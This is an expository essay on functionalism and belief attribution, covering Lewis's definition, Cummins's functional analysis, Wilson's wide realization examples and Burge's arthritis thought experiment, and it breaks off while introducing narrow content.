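# Mental functions as properties of individuals or as roles in systems, and what follows for attributing belief

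## Properties, functional roles and belief

Functionalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that a state counts as a belief, a desire or a pain because of what it does, whatever it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) traces the idea back to Aristotle's account of the soul and to Thomas Hobbes, who compared reasoning with adding and subtracting, but philosophers fully developed it only in the last third of the twentieth century. Philosophers say a person believes something whenever she takes it to be the case, even if she is not thinking about it at the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most of what people believe is mundane, such as that they have heads or that a coffee mug is on the desk. The content of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence and its translation into another language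 have in common.

If a state is a belief because of its role among other states and things, one may ask whether anyone could have a belief alone. A person may need a system around her in order to believe anything, whatever makes her belief possible may be spread across that system, or the system itself may be the believer. These are different claims. Someone can accept that believing requires a system and still deny that the system believes, just as a goalkeeper needs a team and an opponent to save a penalty but is still the one who saves it.

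### Properties, roles and occupants

A thing has an intrinsic property because of how it is in itself, and a relational property only because of how it stands to other things. Mass and shape are intrinsic, while being a parent or the tallest person in the room is relational. A rough test is to imagine an exact duplicate of the thing alone in empty space. A brick's duplicate would have the brick's shape, but a mother's duplicate would not be a mother, because she would have no children. A thing can also gain or lose a relational property without changing in itself, as when a woman asleep in Lisbon becomes an aunt because her sister gives birth in Toronto.

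Relations can hold among the parts of a single thing. A wheel in a clock has the relational property of driving the minute hand, but having such a wheel is an intrinsic property of the clock, since a duplicate clock in empty space would have one too. So even if a state is a belief only in relation to other states, it does not yet follow that the person who has it needs anything outside her body.

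A role is different from its occupant. Suppose that Ines is the treasurer of a gardening club. The treasurer collects subscriptions, pays the bills the committee has approved and reports to the annual meeting. Nobody could describe that role without mentioning members, a committee and a meeting. Ines occupies it this year, and someone else may occupy it next year. The word "treasurer" can refer to either the role or its occupant. "The treasurer reports in March" is about the role and is true whoever has the job, whereas "the treasurer has broken her wrist" is about Ines.

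The comparison fails on how a role is acquired and kept. Ines is treasurer because the members elected her, and she would remain treasurer through a year in which she did nothing. In philosophy of mind, a functional role is the pattern of causes, effects and relations to other states that makes a state the kind of mental state it is. A state occupies such a role by having the right causes and effects.

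Pain is the usual example. Bodily injury tends to cause it. Someone in pain tends to think that her body has been harmed and to want the feeling to stop, and she winces or moans unless a stronger desire stops her. In human beings, the activity of certain nerve fibres may play this role. If some quite different chemistry plays it in a Martian, functionalists say that the Martian is in pain too.

Behaviourists had tried to define mental states by outward behaviour, but hardly any belief leads to a particular behaviour by itself. A man who believes that it will rain, and who likes singing in the rain, leaves his umbrella at home. Functionalists therefore include other mental states in the definition. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, illustrates this with a machine that sells Coke. A machine in state S1 goes into state S2 when it receives a nickel, so a full account of S1 has to mention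 S2. Block does not suppose that the machine wants anything, but he points out that its construction hardly matters, since its parts could lie all over the world and communicate by radio.

### Lewis's definition

Defining belief partly by desire, and desire partly by belief, looks circular. David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to avoid the circle by defining all the mental terms together. He gives the example of a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body and describes what each of them did. The listeners know X, Y and Z only from this story. It describes three roles, and the names stand for whoever occupies them. When the listeners learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they can conclude that X is Plum.

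Lewis treats everyday psychology as a story of this kind about states. A theory of three lines is enough to show the method.

1. Seeing rain tends to cause believing that it is raining.
2. Believing that it is raining, without wanting to stay dry, does not tend to cause taking an umbrella.
3. Believing that it is raining, together with wanting to stay dry, tends to cause taking an umbrella.

"Seeing rain" here means only that rain falls in front of someone's open eyes in good light, so it belongs with "umbrella" among the words that need no definition. The terms to define are "believing that it is raining" and "wanting to stay dry". Call these states B and D, and join the three lines into a single sentence about them, T(B, D). Now put variables in place of the two names:

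T(b, d) means that seeing rain tends to cause b, that b together with d tends to cause taking an umbrella, and that b without d does not.

This is not yet a claim about anything, any more than "he was late" is when nobody has said who he is. It becomes one with the addition of quantifiers, the logical signs for "there is":

∃b ∃d T(b, d)

In words, there are two states that stand in these relations to rain, to umbrellas and to each other. Logicians call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental vocabulary at all. The definition then needs one further clause, which Block writes out for pain and which for belief comes to this:

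x believes that it is raining if and only if ∃b ∃d [T(b, d) and x is in b].

The definition of "x wants to stay dry" ends instead with "x is in d". Each definition mentions both states, but neither is circular, because the right-hand side refers only to rain, umbrellas, causing and being in a state.

Three lines are far too few to pick out a unique set of occupants, which Lewis requires. A wish to keep a borrowed suit clean fits the place of d as well as a wish to stay dry. If two different trios fitted the detective's story, he says, the names would refer to nobody. He therefore starts from a much larger theory, made up of all the platitudes about stimuli, mental states and responses that everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Most of these platitudes, but not all, have to be true. If nothing came close to fitting them, there would be no beliefs or desires, because on this method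 the mental terms either all refer or all fail to.

The full theory also doesn't need a separate entry for each thing a person might believe. Lewis prefers to say that there is one state of belief, which relates people to propositions much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. A stone at twenty degrees is related to the number twenty, but this doesn't imply that its temperature depends on the objects around it. Likewise, calling belief relational in this sense doesn't imply that it depends on the believer's surroundings.

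Lewis's definition requires that T hold in somebody, but he allows that different states may occupy the same role in different species, or even in different people. A man might feel pain for odd reasons and react to it oddly, so that no state in him has the usual causes and effects. A functionalist who wants to count him as being in pain can say that his state plays the usual role in the population to which he belongs. But then whether he is in pain now depends partly on what goes on in other people.

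### Is the belief the occupant or the role?

Suppose that in human beings a certain pattern of neural firing, N, does what T requires of b. Functionalists disagree about whether the belief that it is raining is N itself, as the treasurer is Ines, or the property of being in some state or other that occupies the role. Lewis identifies the belief with the occupant and uses this to argue for materialism. By the meaning of the word, he argues, the belief is whatever occupies the role, so if physiologists find that N occupies it, the belief is N.

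Functionalism was meant to let humans and Martians share a belief even if different physical states play its role in each. The objection to identifying the belief with the state that plays the role is that the Martian would then have a different belief from ours. Those who instead identify it with the role property, the property of having some state that plays the role, can say that both have the same belief, but they face a different problem. If the firing of neurons fully explains why someone reaches for an umbrella, it is hard to see what is left for the role property to cause.

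Block thinks that the two parties are closer than they sound. When Lewis says that pain is a brain state, his claim is like "The winning number is 37", which does not mean that 37 is what all winning numbers have in common. Block reports that Lewis accepted that *having* pain is a functional property, the property of having a state with a certain typical causal role. The same would apply to believing, so on either view "She believes that it is raining" would mean that she has a state in the right role.

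The woman of whom it is true is the bearer of the belief. The definition represents the bearer as x, and its symbols don't limit x to human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that an individual has the mental states in question just in case it has a whole family of states that interact as the theory specifies. This rules out having b alone, without d or any other state for it to interact with, but leaves open what sort of thing can have the family. How much counts as the occupant is a separate question, because the part that most visibly plays the role (the core realization) is usually less than the whole state that suffices for it (the total realization), and that whole may extend beyond the individual (a wide realization).

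### Two other senses of "function"

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Robert Cummins gave an account of what biologists mean by the function of something such as the heart. His account is easy to confuse with Lewis's. Cummins argued against the assumption that a thing's function explains why the thing is there. An artificial pump can circulate blood too, so the fact that blood circulates doesn't imply that there is a heart. According to Cummins, a thing's function helps explain how the system that contains it manages to do something. An assembly line can turn out its product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks follow one another in an organized way. A worker can do many other things, but her function on the line is the capacity that helps explain what the line can do.

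Cummins defines every function relative to such an explanation. Let A be an analysis of how a system S can do G. A component c has the function of doing F in S, relative to A, if and only if c can do F in S, and A adequately explains S's ability to do G in part by citing c's ability to do F. For example, Ines has the function of paying bills relative to an account of how the gardening club settles its debts. Cummins applies this to whole organisms too, so a bee has a function only relative to an analysis of something that contains it, such as the hive.

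Critics complain that this attributes functions too readily. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. Similarly, the heart's thumping explains some of the noise a body makes. According to the encyclopedia, Cummins replies that a function can be called genuine only relative to what researchers want to explain. Cummins is a little more guarded in the 1975 paper, where he grants that the heart's noise makes a poor case for talk of functions. He says such talk is useful only to the extent that the parts are simpler than the whole and different in kind from it, and that their organization provides the explanation. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

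Lewis uses functional roles for another purpose, which is to determine what kind of state something is. A role in his sense consists of the causes and effects that the common-sense theory specifies, regardless of who is explaining what. Block accordingly treats Cummins's functional analysis as a style of explanation and functionalism about the mind as a thesis about what mental states are. Cummins holds that only parts of systems have functions, and functionalists hold that beliefs are functional states. These claims do not imply that a believer must be part of a larger system, because "function" has a different sense in each. Besides, when the part is a state of Ines, the system that contains it may be no larger than Ines.

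Another view is that a thing's history determines its function. The heart's function is to pump because pumping is what earlier hearts did that helped their owners survive and leave descendants, and a heart too diseased to pump still has that function. On the usual reading of Cummins's definition, the diseased heart has lost the function because it can no longer pump. Cummins argued against bringing in selection at all. Some single-celled organisms in fresh water have a small organ, the contractile vacuole, that expels excess water, but related species in the sea have it too, although they face the opposite problem. He concluded that what the organ does cannot explain why an organism has it. The argument is less damaging than it looks, because he concedes that selection weeds out bad genetic plans, and a defender of historical functions may need no more than that. The important case for the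 mind is one where states in two individuals have exactly matching causes and effects but different evolutionary or learning histories. Lewis's definition gives both states the same role, whereas Ruth Millikan, who calls the historical kind of function "proper function", could assign them different proper functions.

### Three theories of belief

Suppose that Tom's sister says he believes there is beer in the fridge. Philosophers disagree about what would make her right.

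According to representationalism, to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that works in the right way. Whether Tom believes there is beer in the fridge depends on whether he has stored a representation with that content and can use it in reasoning and planning. For example, it should lead him to conclude that the beer is getting warm when he hears that the fridge has broken down, and help send him to the kitchen when he wants a beer. Storage alone is not enough, since Tom could represent beer in the fridge while merely hoping it is there. Jerry Fodor took such representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. Others liken them to maps, partly because moving one item on a map changes its distance from everything else, just as changing one's mind about one thing often seems to change many beliefs at once.

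Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and think in the ways typical of someone who believes it, regardless of what is stored in the mind. Whether Tom believes there is beer in his fridge depends on whether he would go there if he wanted one, say yes to a guest who asked, and be surprised by an empty shelf. But Tom could have this belief and still not go to the fridge because he has given up drinking, or say no because he is hiding the beer from the guest. Early dispositionalists, who hoped to define belief by outward behaviour alone, had no good way of allowing for such cases. Later ones take a person's other beliefs and desires into account, and they count private reactions such as felt surprise. This means giving up on explaining belief in wholly non-mental terms, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a Ramsey-style definition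 might have made such an explanation possible.

According to interpretivism, to believe something is to be best understood, by a suitable interpreter, as believing it. Tom has the belief if attributing it to him, along with various other beliefs and desires, makes better sense of his conduct than the alternatives do. His conduct includes telling his friends not to bring drinks, walking past the shop without stopping and putting out glasses. Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting people's behaviour by assuming that they act rationally on their beliefs and desires. He holds that a system has beliefs if taking this stance reveals a pattern that nobody could practicably get from physics or from knowledge of the system's design, and he accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have some. Donald Davidson also requires that an interpreter could come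 to understand the creature's utterances as a language. Both allow that two incompatible interpretations may sometimes fit equally well, and that there is then no fact about which is correct.

The three tests will nearly always agree about Tom, but they differ about Rudolfo, a visitor in the same encyclopedia entry who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and follows football. Nobody knows what is inside him. A dispositionalist or an interpretivist can already say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist can suspect that he does, but would be wrong if Rudolfo turned out to have no representations of the right sort.

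Some dispositionalists, interpretivists and representationalists are functionalists. A dispositionalist can define belief functionally by its effects alone, and an interpretivist can treat functional states as posits of the interpreter's scheme. Representationalism and functionalism are harder to combine than the number of philosophers who hold both would suggest. If a state in Tom represents beer partly because of what he or his ancestors learned to track, its present causes and effects do not fully determine what it represents. Someone with a different past and the same pattern of causes and effects would share Tom's belief under Lewis's definition but might not under Millikan's account.

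## Blood pressure and fitness: why a role needs a system

A wheel that drives a clock's minute hand stops doing so when it is removed from the clock, though its teeth and weight stay the same. Likewise, if a few brain cells in a dish fired in the pattern that normally plays the role of believing that it is raining, the firing would not cause anyone to reach for an umbrella. It is harder to say how much has to surround a state before it can play its role, and whether one person is ever enough.

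Philosophers discuss this question in terms of realization. A physical state realizes a mental property when someone has the mental property because of being in that physical state. In *Two Views of Realization*, Robert Wilson (2001) attributes two theses about this relation to most philosophers of mind. The sufficiency thesis is that a realizer is metaphysically sufficient for the property it realizes, so the property could not possibly be absent when the realizer is present. The constitutivity thesis is that a realizer consists entirely of intrinsic physical states of the individual who has the property. Wilson argues that for many properties, no single realizer satisfies both.

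The sufficiency thesis is a weaker version of an older materialist view, which identified pain with a type of brain state and so took that state to be both necessary and sufficient for pain. Materialists gave up the claim of necessity once they accepted that a Martian might be in pain without that brain state. Giving up sufficiency as well would leave little of the idea that the physical facts fix the mental ones. The constitutivity thesis is appealing because it fits things like minerals, whose behaviour chemists explain by what they are made of and how it is arranged. Together, the two theses imply that people who match molecule for molecule have all the same mental properties, wherever they live.

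Wilson does not number the steps of his argument against this, but in order they come to the following.

1. A state is a mental state of a certain kind because of its functional role.
2. A state has the causes and effects that make up its role only when the rest of some system is in a suitable condition.
3. So the state does not suffice for the mental property by itself. Only a state of the whole system does.
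4. If two individuals could match exactly on the inside and still differ in some property, then no state inside an individual suffices for that property.
5. Some beliefs are properties of this kind.
6. So the system whose state suffices for those beliefs extends beyond the believer.

Blood pressure illustrates why a part needs its system to fill a role, and fitness illustrates how that system can be larger than the individual. Neither example shows that people who are internally identical can have different beliefs. To support that claim, Wilson relies on thought experiments by Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, including Burge's case of a patient who misuses the word "arthritis".

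### A pressure of 120/80

The two numbers in a blood pressure reading give the pressure in the arteries, in millimetres of mercury, when the heart contracts and when it relaxes. A doctor explaining a patient's reading will most readily point to the patient's heart and arteries. In Wilson's example, the heart is strong, the arteries are clogged and the reading is 120/80.

A strong heart and clogged arteries do not guarantee a reading of 120/80. Physiologists estimate a person's average pressure by multiplying the flow of blood from the heart by the resistance of the vessels. Much of that resistance comes from the arterioles, the small vessels that branch from the arteries. A reading of 120/80 corresponds to an average of about 93, so if the heart pumps five litres a minute, the resistance must be 93 ÷ 5, or 18.6 units. If the arterioles then widen and the resistance falls by a quarter, to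 about 14 units, while the heart still pumps five litres a minute, the average pressure drops to about 70, even though the heart is as strong and the arteries as clogged as before.

Wilson describes such cases with a distinction taken from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. The core realization of a property is the state of the part of a system that people most readily identify as crucial in causing or sustaining it. For blood pressure, this is the state of the heart and arteries. The total realization is a state of the whole system that includes the core and suffices for the property, so it also includes the arterioles, capillaries, veins and blood. What counts as the core depends partly on who is asking, and a surgeon whose patient is bleeding might point to the volume of blood instead.

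A total realization of the person's blood pressure includes only states of her circulatory system, so her brown hair is not part of it. The oxygen in the room is not part of it either, although she would soon have no blood pressure without it. Wilson calls the oxygen a background condition, meaning something a system needs in order to exist and work but that is not a state of the system.

The same distinction applies to mental states. The activity of certain nerve fibres is at most the core realization of pain, since it leads to wincing and worry only with the help of receptors in the skin, neurons in the spinal cord and several regions of the brain. Wilson (2009), in *The Transitivity of Material Constitution*, considers the argument that Eve's belief is realized by a detailed neural state because it is realized by a representation in her head, which is in turn realized by that neural state.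 The conclusion does not follow, because the premise about the belief is plausible only for its core realization, while the premise about the representation concerns its total realization. A neuroscientist may one day find the representation in Eve's head without having found everything that makes it a belief with that content.

### One hare in two habitats

The circulatory system lies inside the person whose blood pressure the doctor measures. For other properties, the system is larger than the individual. Wilson's clearest example is fitness, which in biology means an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in its environment. Biologists represent survival by a probability between 0 and 1, and reproduction by an expected number of offspring, such as 2.2. According to Wilson, "has a probability of surviving of 0.7" is meaningless without an implicit reference to an environment.

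Suppose a hare in its white winter coat lives on a hillside that stays under snow for twelve weeks. The foxes that hunt there have trouble seeing it against the snow, and its chance of surviving any one week is 0.97. If the weeks are independent, its chance of surviving all twelve is 0.97¹², or about 0.7. Now suppose somebody moves the hare to a valley where no snow falls that winter. Its coat, muscles and hearing are unchanged, but the foxes in the valley can see it from far away, so its chance of surviving a week is only 0.9, and its chance of surviving all twelve is 0.9¹², or about 0.28.

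Nothing inside the hare changed, so nothing inside it can have been sufficient for its fitness of 0.7. The sufficient condition was a state of the hare together with something like its niche, including the snow and the foxes. Wilson calls this a wide realization, which is a total realization whose non-core part does not lie entirely within the individual who has the property. If the non-core part does lie entirely within the individual, as with blood pressure, he calls the realization entity-bounded. Fitness's wide realization is easy to miss because biologists usually compare organisms in the same environment and have no need to mention the environment.

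In both places, the hare had a 0.7 chance of surviving on snow and a 0.28 chance of surviving without it. An exact duplicate of the hare would have the same pair of conditional chances, just as a duplicate of a fragile vase would be fragile. But the pair is not the hare's fitness, because it leaves open which of the two chances applies. Denis Walsh has proposed something similar for thought, namely that a physiological state determines what someone is thinking only relative to a context. Wilson objects that the physiological state then suffices only together with the context, so still no single realizer satisfies both theses.

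### Signing a withdrawal slip

The natural choice for the core realization of the hare's 0.7 is its white coat, which is part of the hare. In other cases, even the core lies partly outside the individual. When a bank customer withdraws fifty pounds by signing a slip, the most natural candidate for the core is her signing the slip, which involves a pen and paper as well as her hand. The rest of the total realization includes her account, the cashier's authority to pay her and the rules of the bank. If she made the same movements on a birthday card, she would not withdraw any money. Wilson calls a realization radically wide when its core does not lie entirely within the individual, and he finds the clearest examples in social actions such as withdrawing money, voting and committing a felony.

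| Property | Who or what has it | Core realization | Rest of the total realization | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure of 120/80 | The patient | State of her heart and arteries | State of the rest of her circulatory system | Entity-bounded |
| 0.7 chance of surviving the winter | The hare | Its white coat | The rest of the hare, the snow and the foxes | Wide |
| Withdrawing fifty pounds | The customer | Her signing the slip, with pen and paper | Her account, the cashier and the bank's rules | Radically wide |

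Wilson groups beliefs with fitness, as properties whose core is inside the individual but whose total realization extends beyond it. He thinks beliefs belong to what he calls our folk psychological system, which presumably involves social relations. But he considers fear, imagining a movement and recognizing objects by touch good candidates for entity-bounded realization.

### Two kinds of isolation

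The claim that there are no beliefs in isolation can mean that a state cannot be a belief apart from a person, or that a person cannot have beliefs apart from the world. Only the first is widely accepted. The firing cells in the dish have no desires or other beliefs to combine with, so on any functionalist theory they believe nothing and contain no belief.

Even so, functionalists disagree about how many other states a belief or a pain requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem with requiring too many. If pain has to interact with articulate beliefs about one's body, an animal without such beliefs cannot share our pains. And if a belief has to interact with others exactly as it does in me, hardly anyone who reasons differently can share it. Lewis and Shoemaker reply that a creature's states need to fit the theory only approximately, or fit only the part that matters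 most for the state in question, but nobody has said precisely how close the fit must be.

The claim about persons is controversial, but Wilson's argument allows that a castaway who has been alone for ten years can believe that it is raining. She grew up among other people, learned her words from them and still gets wet when it rains. Even if she lost all contact with her surroundings, her past might still count. Wilson and Craver (2006), in *Realization*, argue that philosophers should allow for realizations that include a thing's history, because a forger's perfect copy of a dollar bill is not a dollar bill. The disputed case is a molecular duplicate of the castaway that has just come into existence in empty space, with no surroundings and no past. Individualists about the mind hold that it would have the same beliefs as she has, at least briefly. Wilson denies this for beliefs whose realization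 is wide.

### Dependence, spread and bearer

Even if Wilson is right about belief, depending on a system, being spread over it and belonging to it are different things, and the examples show how one can hold without another.

A patient's blood pressure depends on the oxygen in the room, but it is not spread over the room, because the oxygen is only a background condition. So a property can depend on something without being spread over it. The hare's fitness depends on the snow, and it is also spread over the hillside if Wilson is right that the snow belongs to its total realization. Even then, the 0.7 chance of surviving the winter belongs to the hare. The system of hare, snow and foxes may have some chance of lasting until spring, but that is a different chance and probably a different number. Biologists do attribute fitness to things larger than organisms, including whole species. When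 they attribute it to a species, they mean the species' own prospects, and they don't infer these from the fact that each member's fitness depends on its environment.

Concluding that the system is the bearer requires a further premise, such as that a property always belongs to whatever contains its total realization, but the hare is a counterexample to that premise.

A subtler premise comes from "flat" theories of realization, such as Jaegwon Kim's. As Endicott explains in *Flat Versus Dimensioned*, these theories require the realized property and the realizing property to belong to the same individual. If the total realization of the hare's fitness is a state of the hare and hillside together, a flat theory may seem to imply that the fitness belongs to both together.

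There are two ways to avoid this. Carl Gillett rejects flat theories. A diamond is hard because of the properties of its carbon atoms and the way they bond, but no carbon atom is hard, so the realizing properties belong to the parts and the realized property to the whole. Endicott prefers to combine the two approaches. In his view, the atoms' properties give the whole diamond a lattice structure, and this structure, which belongs to the diamond, plays the role of hardness. One could treat the hare the same way. Living on a snow-covered hillside with particular foxes is a relational property of the hare, and together with the state of the hare's body it suffices for the 0.7. So even someone who insists on a single bearer can choose the hare.

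Wilson also gives a positive reason for treating individuals as the bearers of mental states. People and other organisms have boundaries, hold together and continue through time. The systems inside them have properties too, but we do not usually credit those systems with the person's mental states. A surgeon can damage a visual system, but the patient is the one who sees or fails to see. Wilson thinks the same holds for systems that people are part of. My belief that Paris is the capital of France belongs to me, even if its realization extends to other speakers of English.

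This is persuasive about hillsides but weaker as a general rule, because some systems that contain people also have fairly clear boundaries, hold together and last for a long time. Wilson's reason would not exclude them merely for being large. He acknowledges part of the difficulty in a later paper, *Realization* (2004), where he calls the idea of a system the central unexplained notion in his account. He also admits that a predator-prey system is an individual only in an extended sense, if at all, whereas a digestive system is a kind of individual. If systems vary this much, we cannot infer from the examples of hares and hillsides that no larger system ever has beliefs. Anyone who thinks a particular system does have beliefs will have to argue for it from the features of that system.

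### Is everything outside the body only background?

Someone could accept that the hare's chances depend on the snow but deny that the snow is part of what realizes them. Wilson himself treats oxygen as a background condition of blood pressure, and the snow, the bank and the believer's surroundings could be treated the same way. All realizations would then lie within the individual, and the constitutivity thesis would be safe.

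Wilson replies that this is implausible for social actions. When a customer signs a slip, holding the pen and writing on the paper are things she does, not general features of the circumstances in which she does something else. This is a good point about signing, but it does not help much with belief, since Wilson does not claim that the core of a belief extends beyond the believer.

His other reply is that if we may put as much as we like into the background, a single neuron firing could totally realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green. We would only have to supply a different background for each state, including the rest of the brain. Nobody wants to say that the neuron realizes all these states, so there must be some limit on what counts as background.

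An opponent can accept a limit and place it at the skin, arguing that an organism, unlike a neuron, is a genuine system. On this view, the rest of the brain belongs to the realization but the snow does not. The example of the single neuron does not refute her, but she must give up the sufficiency thesis for the hare, because its body was in the same state in the valley, where its chance was only 0.28.

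She may not mind, since Endicott has suggested that a realizer need not suffice for what it realizes. It may instead be an INUS condition, which is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. A dropped match that burns down a barn is an example. The match would have gone out without dry hay, the match and the hay together were enough, and lightning could also have burned the barn down. Endicott adds that it is difficult to decide whether to call something a realizer or a background condition, and that the choice often depends on our interests.

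Wilson would resist this last point. He says that we discover what makes up a digestive system rather than invent it, and he thinks the same of cognitive systems. But he concedes that, strictly speaking, even a total realization suffices only together with its background conditions. He therefore needs a principled reason for counting the snow but not the oxygen as part of the realization, and that reason depends on the notion of a system, which he later calls unexplained. The objection thus makes it doubtful whether there is always a fact about how far a realization spreads. It does not show that the hare's chances, or anyone's beliefs, are independent of the surroundings, since both would depend on the surroundings even if these were only background conditions.

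### Roles that stop at the surface of the body

A different objection is that we can choose how to describe a role. Wilson and Craver point out that we can describe a mousetrap as firing, as catching mice or as protecting a cookie jar. Firing involves only a trigger, a latch and a bar, but catching mice also requires a mouse. If we described the roles of mental states as narrowly as we describe the trap's role when we say it fires, perhaps a lone individual could have them.

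The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls theories that do this "short-arm" theories, because their inputs and outputs stop at the senses and the nerves that control the muscles. A "long-arm" theory mentions things in the world, such as lemons and fire trucks. The three-line theory of rain and umbrellas that illustrated Lewis's method is long-arm. A short-arm version would run roughly as follows.

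1. Stimulation of the eyes in pattern E tends to cause b.
2. State b without d does not tend to cause muscle signals M.
3. State b together with d tends to cause muscle signals M.

The castaway's duplicate in empty space could have states that fit all three lines. Nothing stimulates its eyes, but the lines only describe what would tend to happen if something did.

On a short-arm theory, if E and M are patterns in human nerves, a Martian with different nerves cannot share our beliefs, however similar its behaviour and reasoning. Lewis could not use such a theory anyway, since no platitude mentions the nerve signals that raise an umbrella. A more abstract description of E and M would include the Martian, but it might also include things that clearly have no mind, such as the economy of Bolivia, in Block's example. It is not clear that any description would include the Martian but exclude the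 economy.

A long-arm theory does not require a believer to have a surrounding world just because it mentions rain, so what seems a good reason to prefer long-arm theories may not show that believers need a world. A vase is fragile if it would break when struck, even if no hammers exist. The duplicate in empty space may likewise have a state that *would* arise if rain fell in front of its open eyes. If "tends to cause" means only this, the duplicate can have the long-arm role too.

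"Tends to cause" can also refer to what usually causes the state in the surroundings where the individual lives or has lived. On this reading, the duplicate cannot have the role, because it has no such surroundings. Two people who match on the inside could also differ in role, if different things usually cause their matching states. According to the encyclopedia, long-arm theories would mean that people in different environments could not share all their beliefs, which seems to require this reading.

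Wilson faces the same choice over pain. In his main text he says that pain has an entity-bounded realization, because the system responsible for it is inside the organism. In a note he adds that this depends on one's theory of pain. If pain is a web of causes and effects and some of them lie outside the body, as he takes common sense to imply, then pain has a wide realization. He also worries that Lewis's method makes every mental state wide if any one is, because it defines them all together by a single theory. But if the theory concerns only what would happen if things outside the body were present, neither result follows, because a tendency can lie within the body even when the causes and effects lie outside it.

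A functionalist can therefore treat belief as a property that a thing can have on its own, like fragility, or as one that depends partly on its surroundings, like a hare's 0.7 chance of surviving the winter. Defining belief by its role doesn't settle which view is right. To show that belief depends partly on surroundings, one would have to find two people who are internally identical but believe different things.

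## A patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh

The best-known attempt to find such a pair concerns a man with a sore thigh. In *Individualism and the mental*, Burge (1979) gives a three-step argument that compares the man with himself as he would have been if the people around him had used one word differently.

The patient has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He thinks it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, that stiff joints are a symptom, and that arthritis is better than liver cancer. Then his thigh begins to ache, and he tells his doctor he is afraid the arthritis has spread there. The doctor replies that it can't have, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

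Burge then asks us to imagine the same man in a different community. From birth until he speaks to the doctor, his body goes through the same states, he has the same aches and mental images, and he hears and says the same words. In both communities he picked up "arthritis" from casual conversation or reading, and nobody encouraged him to apply it to thighs or discouraged him from doing so. But in the imagined community, doctors, dictionary writers and well-informed lay people use "arthritis" for various rheumatoid ailments outside the joints as well. We can call this wider group of ailments tharthritis.

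In his third step, Burge says what the man believes there. The man believes that he has tharthritis in his thigh, which may well be true. He does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, because none of his words means arthritis and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the idea of it. So the man is the same on the inside in both communities, but his beliefs differ because other people use a word differently.

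Burge's argument resembles an earlier one about the meaning of words. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, imagines a planet called Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is not H₂O but another compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes the same. In 1750 nobody on either planet can tell the difference. Yet when Oscar, on Earth, says "water", he refers to H₂O, and when his double on Twin Earth says "water", he refers to XYZ. (Oscar's body is mostly water, so he could not really have an exact double there, but Putnam gives other examples without this flaw, such as pans made of aluminium on one planet and molybdenum on the other.)

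Putnam was writing about what words refer to, and he says that the two Oscars are in the same psychological state. Burge and others extended the argument to beliefs: Oscar believes that water is wet, but his double has never come across water and has no beliefs about it. Putnam also says that he cannot tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" still refers to elms because other speakers can tell them apart. The elm example is closer to the patient's case, because the patient's physical surroundings are the same in both communities.

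### What depends on other people

The two patients would respond in the same way to the same stimuli. If their beliefs still differ, those beliefs cannot consist only in each man's internal tendencies. The belief about arthritis would then depend partly on the patient's surroundings, as the hare's chance of surviving the winter depends on its surroundings and a vase's fragility does not.

The belief still belongs to the patient. The doctor thinks it is false, and so would anyone who had looked up "arthritis" in a dictionary. Other speakers make it possible for him to believe that he has arthritis in his thigh, but neither they nor the community as a whole need to believe it.

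It is less clear whether the belief is spread over the community. Wilson would say that it has a wide realization. Burge calls his own view anti-individualism. In *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez 2014), he explains it as the claim that most mental states that represent something depend on relations to a wider environment for being the kinds of states they are. This does not imply that the states are located in the environment. An ink pattern on an envelope is a postmark only if a post office stamped it, but the postmark is still on the envelope. A reviewer of *Foundations of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes Burge to hold something similar about meanings. Putnam had declared that they "just ain't in the head", whereas Burge, on this reading, thinks that they are in the head, though things outside it help determine which meanings they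 are.

The case also does not show that every belief depends on other people. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, complains that philosophers commonly assume it does. Burge himself says that relations to other speakers matter especially for concepts that people express in language, whereas perception depends on causal relations to the physical world, including those in a species' evolutionary past. The patient's belief that something hurts might therefore be the same in both communities.

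### Does the patient have the concept of arthritis?

Gabriel Segal doubts that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* reports that Segal finds it odd to say that someone has the concept of arthritis if he doesn't realize that it affects only joints. Segal thinks the patient has his own concept, which he wrongly associates with the English word "arthritis". The patient's belief is hard to express in English, but it could be the same in both communities.

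If this were right, the patient could have told the doctor that he meant something broader. Instead he defers to the doctor, which suggests that he meant the same disease as the doctor all along. Segal might answer that the patient defers only about how to use the word. Patterson, in *Individualism and Semantic Development*, offers some support for describing people's concepts in their own terms. She argues that psychologists who study how children learn words are not committed to describing a child's concepts as the ones adults attach to the same words. When a toddler calls a horse "dog", for example, we need not conclude that she falsely believes horses are dogs.

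But the patient knows most of what an ordinary adult knows about arthritis, and few people can define the diseases they talk about. If one such mistake meant that someone lacked the concept, hardly anyone would have the medical beliefs we attribute to them every day. Segal's view is consistent, but if we accepted it, we would have to revise many ordinary reports of what people believe.

### A content that both patients share

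Other critics accept that the patients have different beliefs in the ordinary sense, but think psychology also needs another kind of content. Both men make an appointment, point to the same place and say the same sentence, and it seems that something they share should explain this. Philosophers call it narrow content, meaning content that depends only on the person himself and not on his surroundings. The content that differs between the two patients is called wide, or broad, content.

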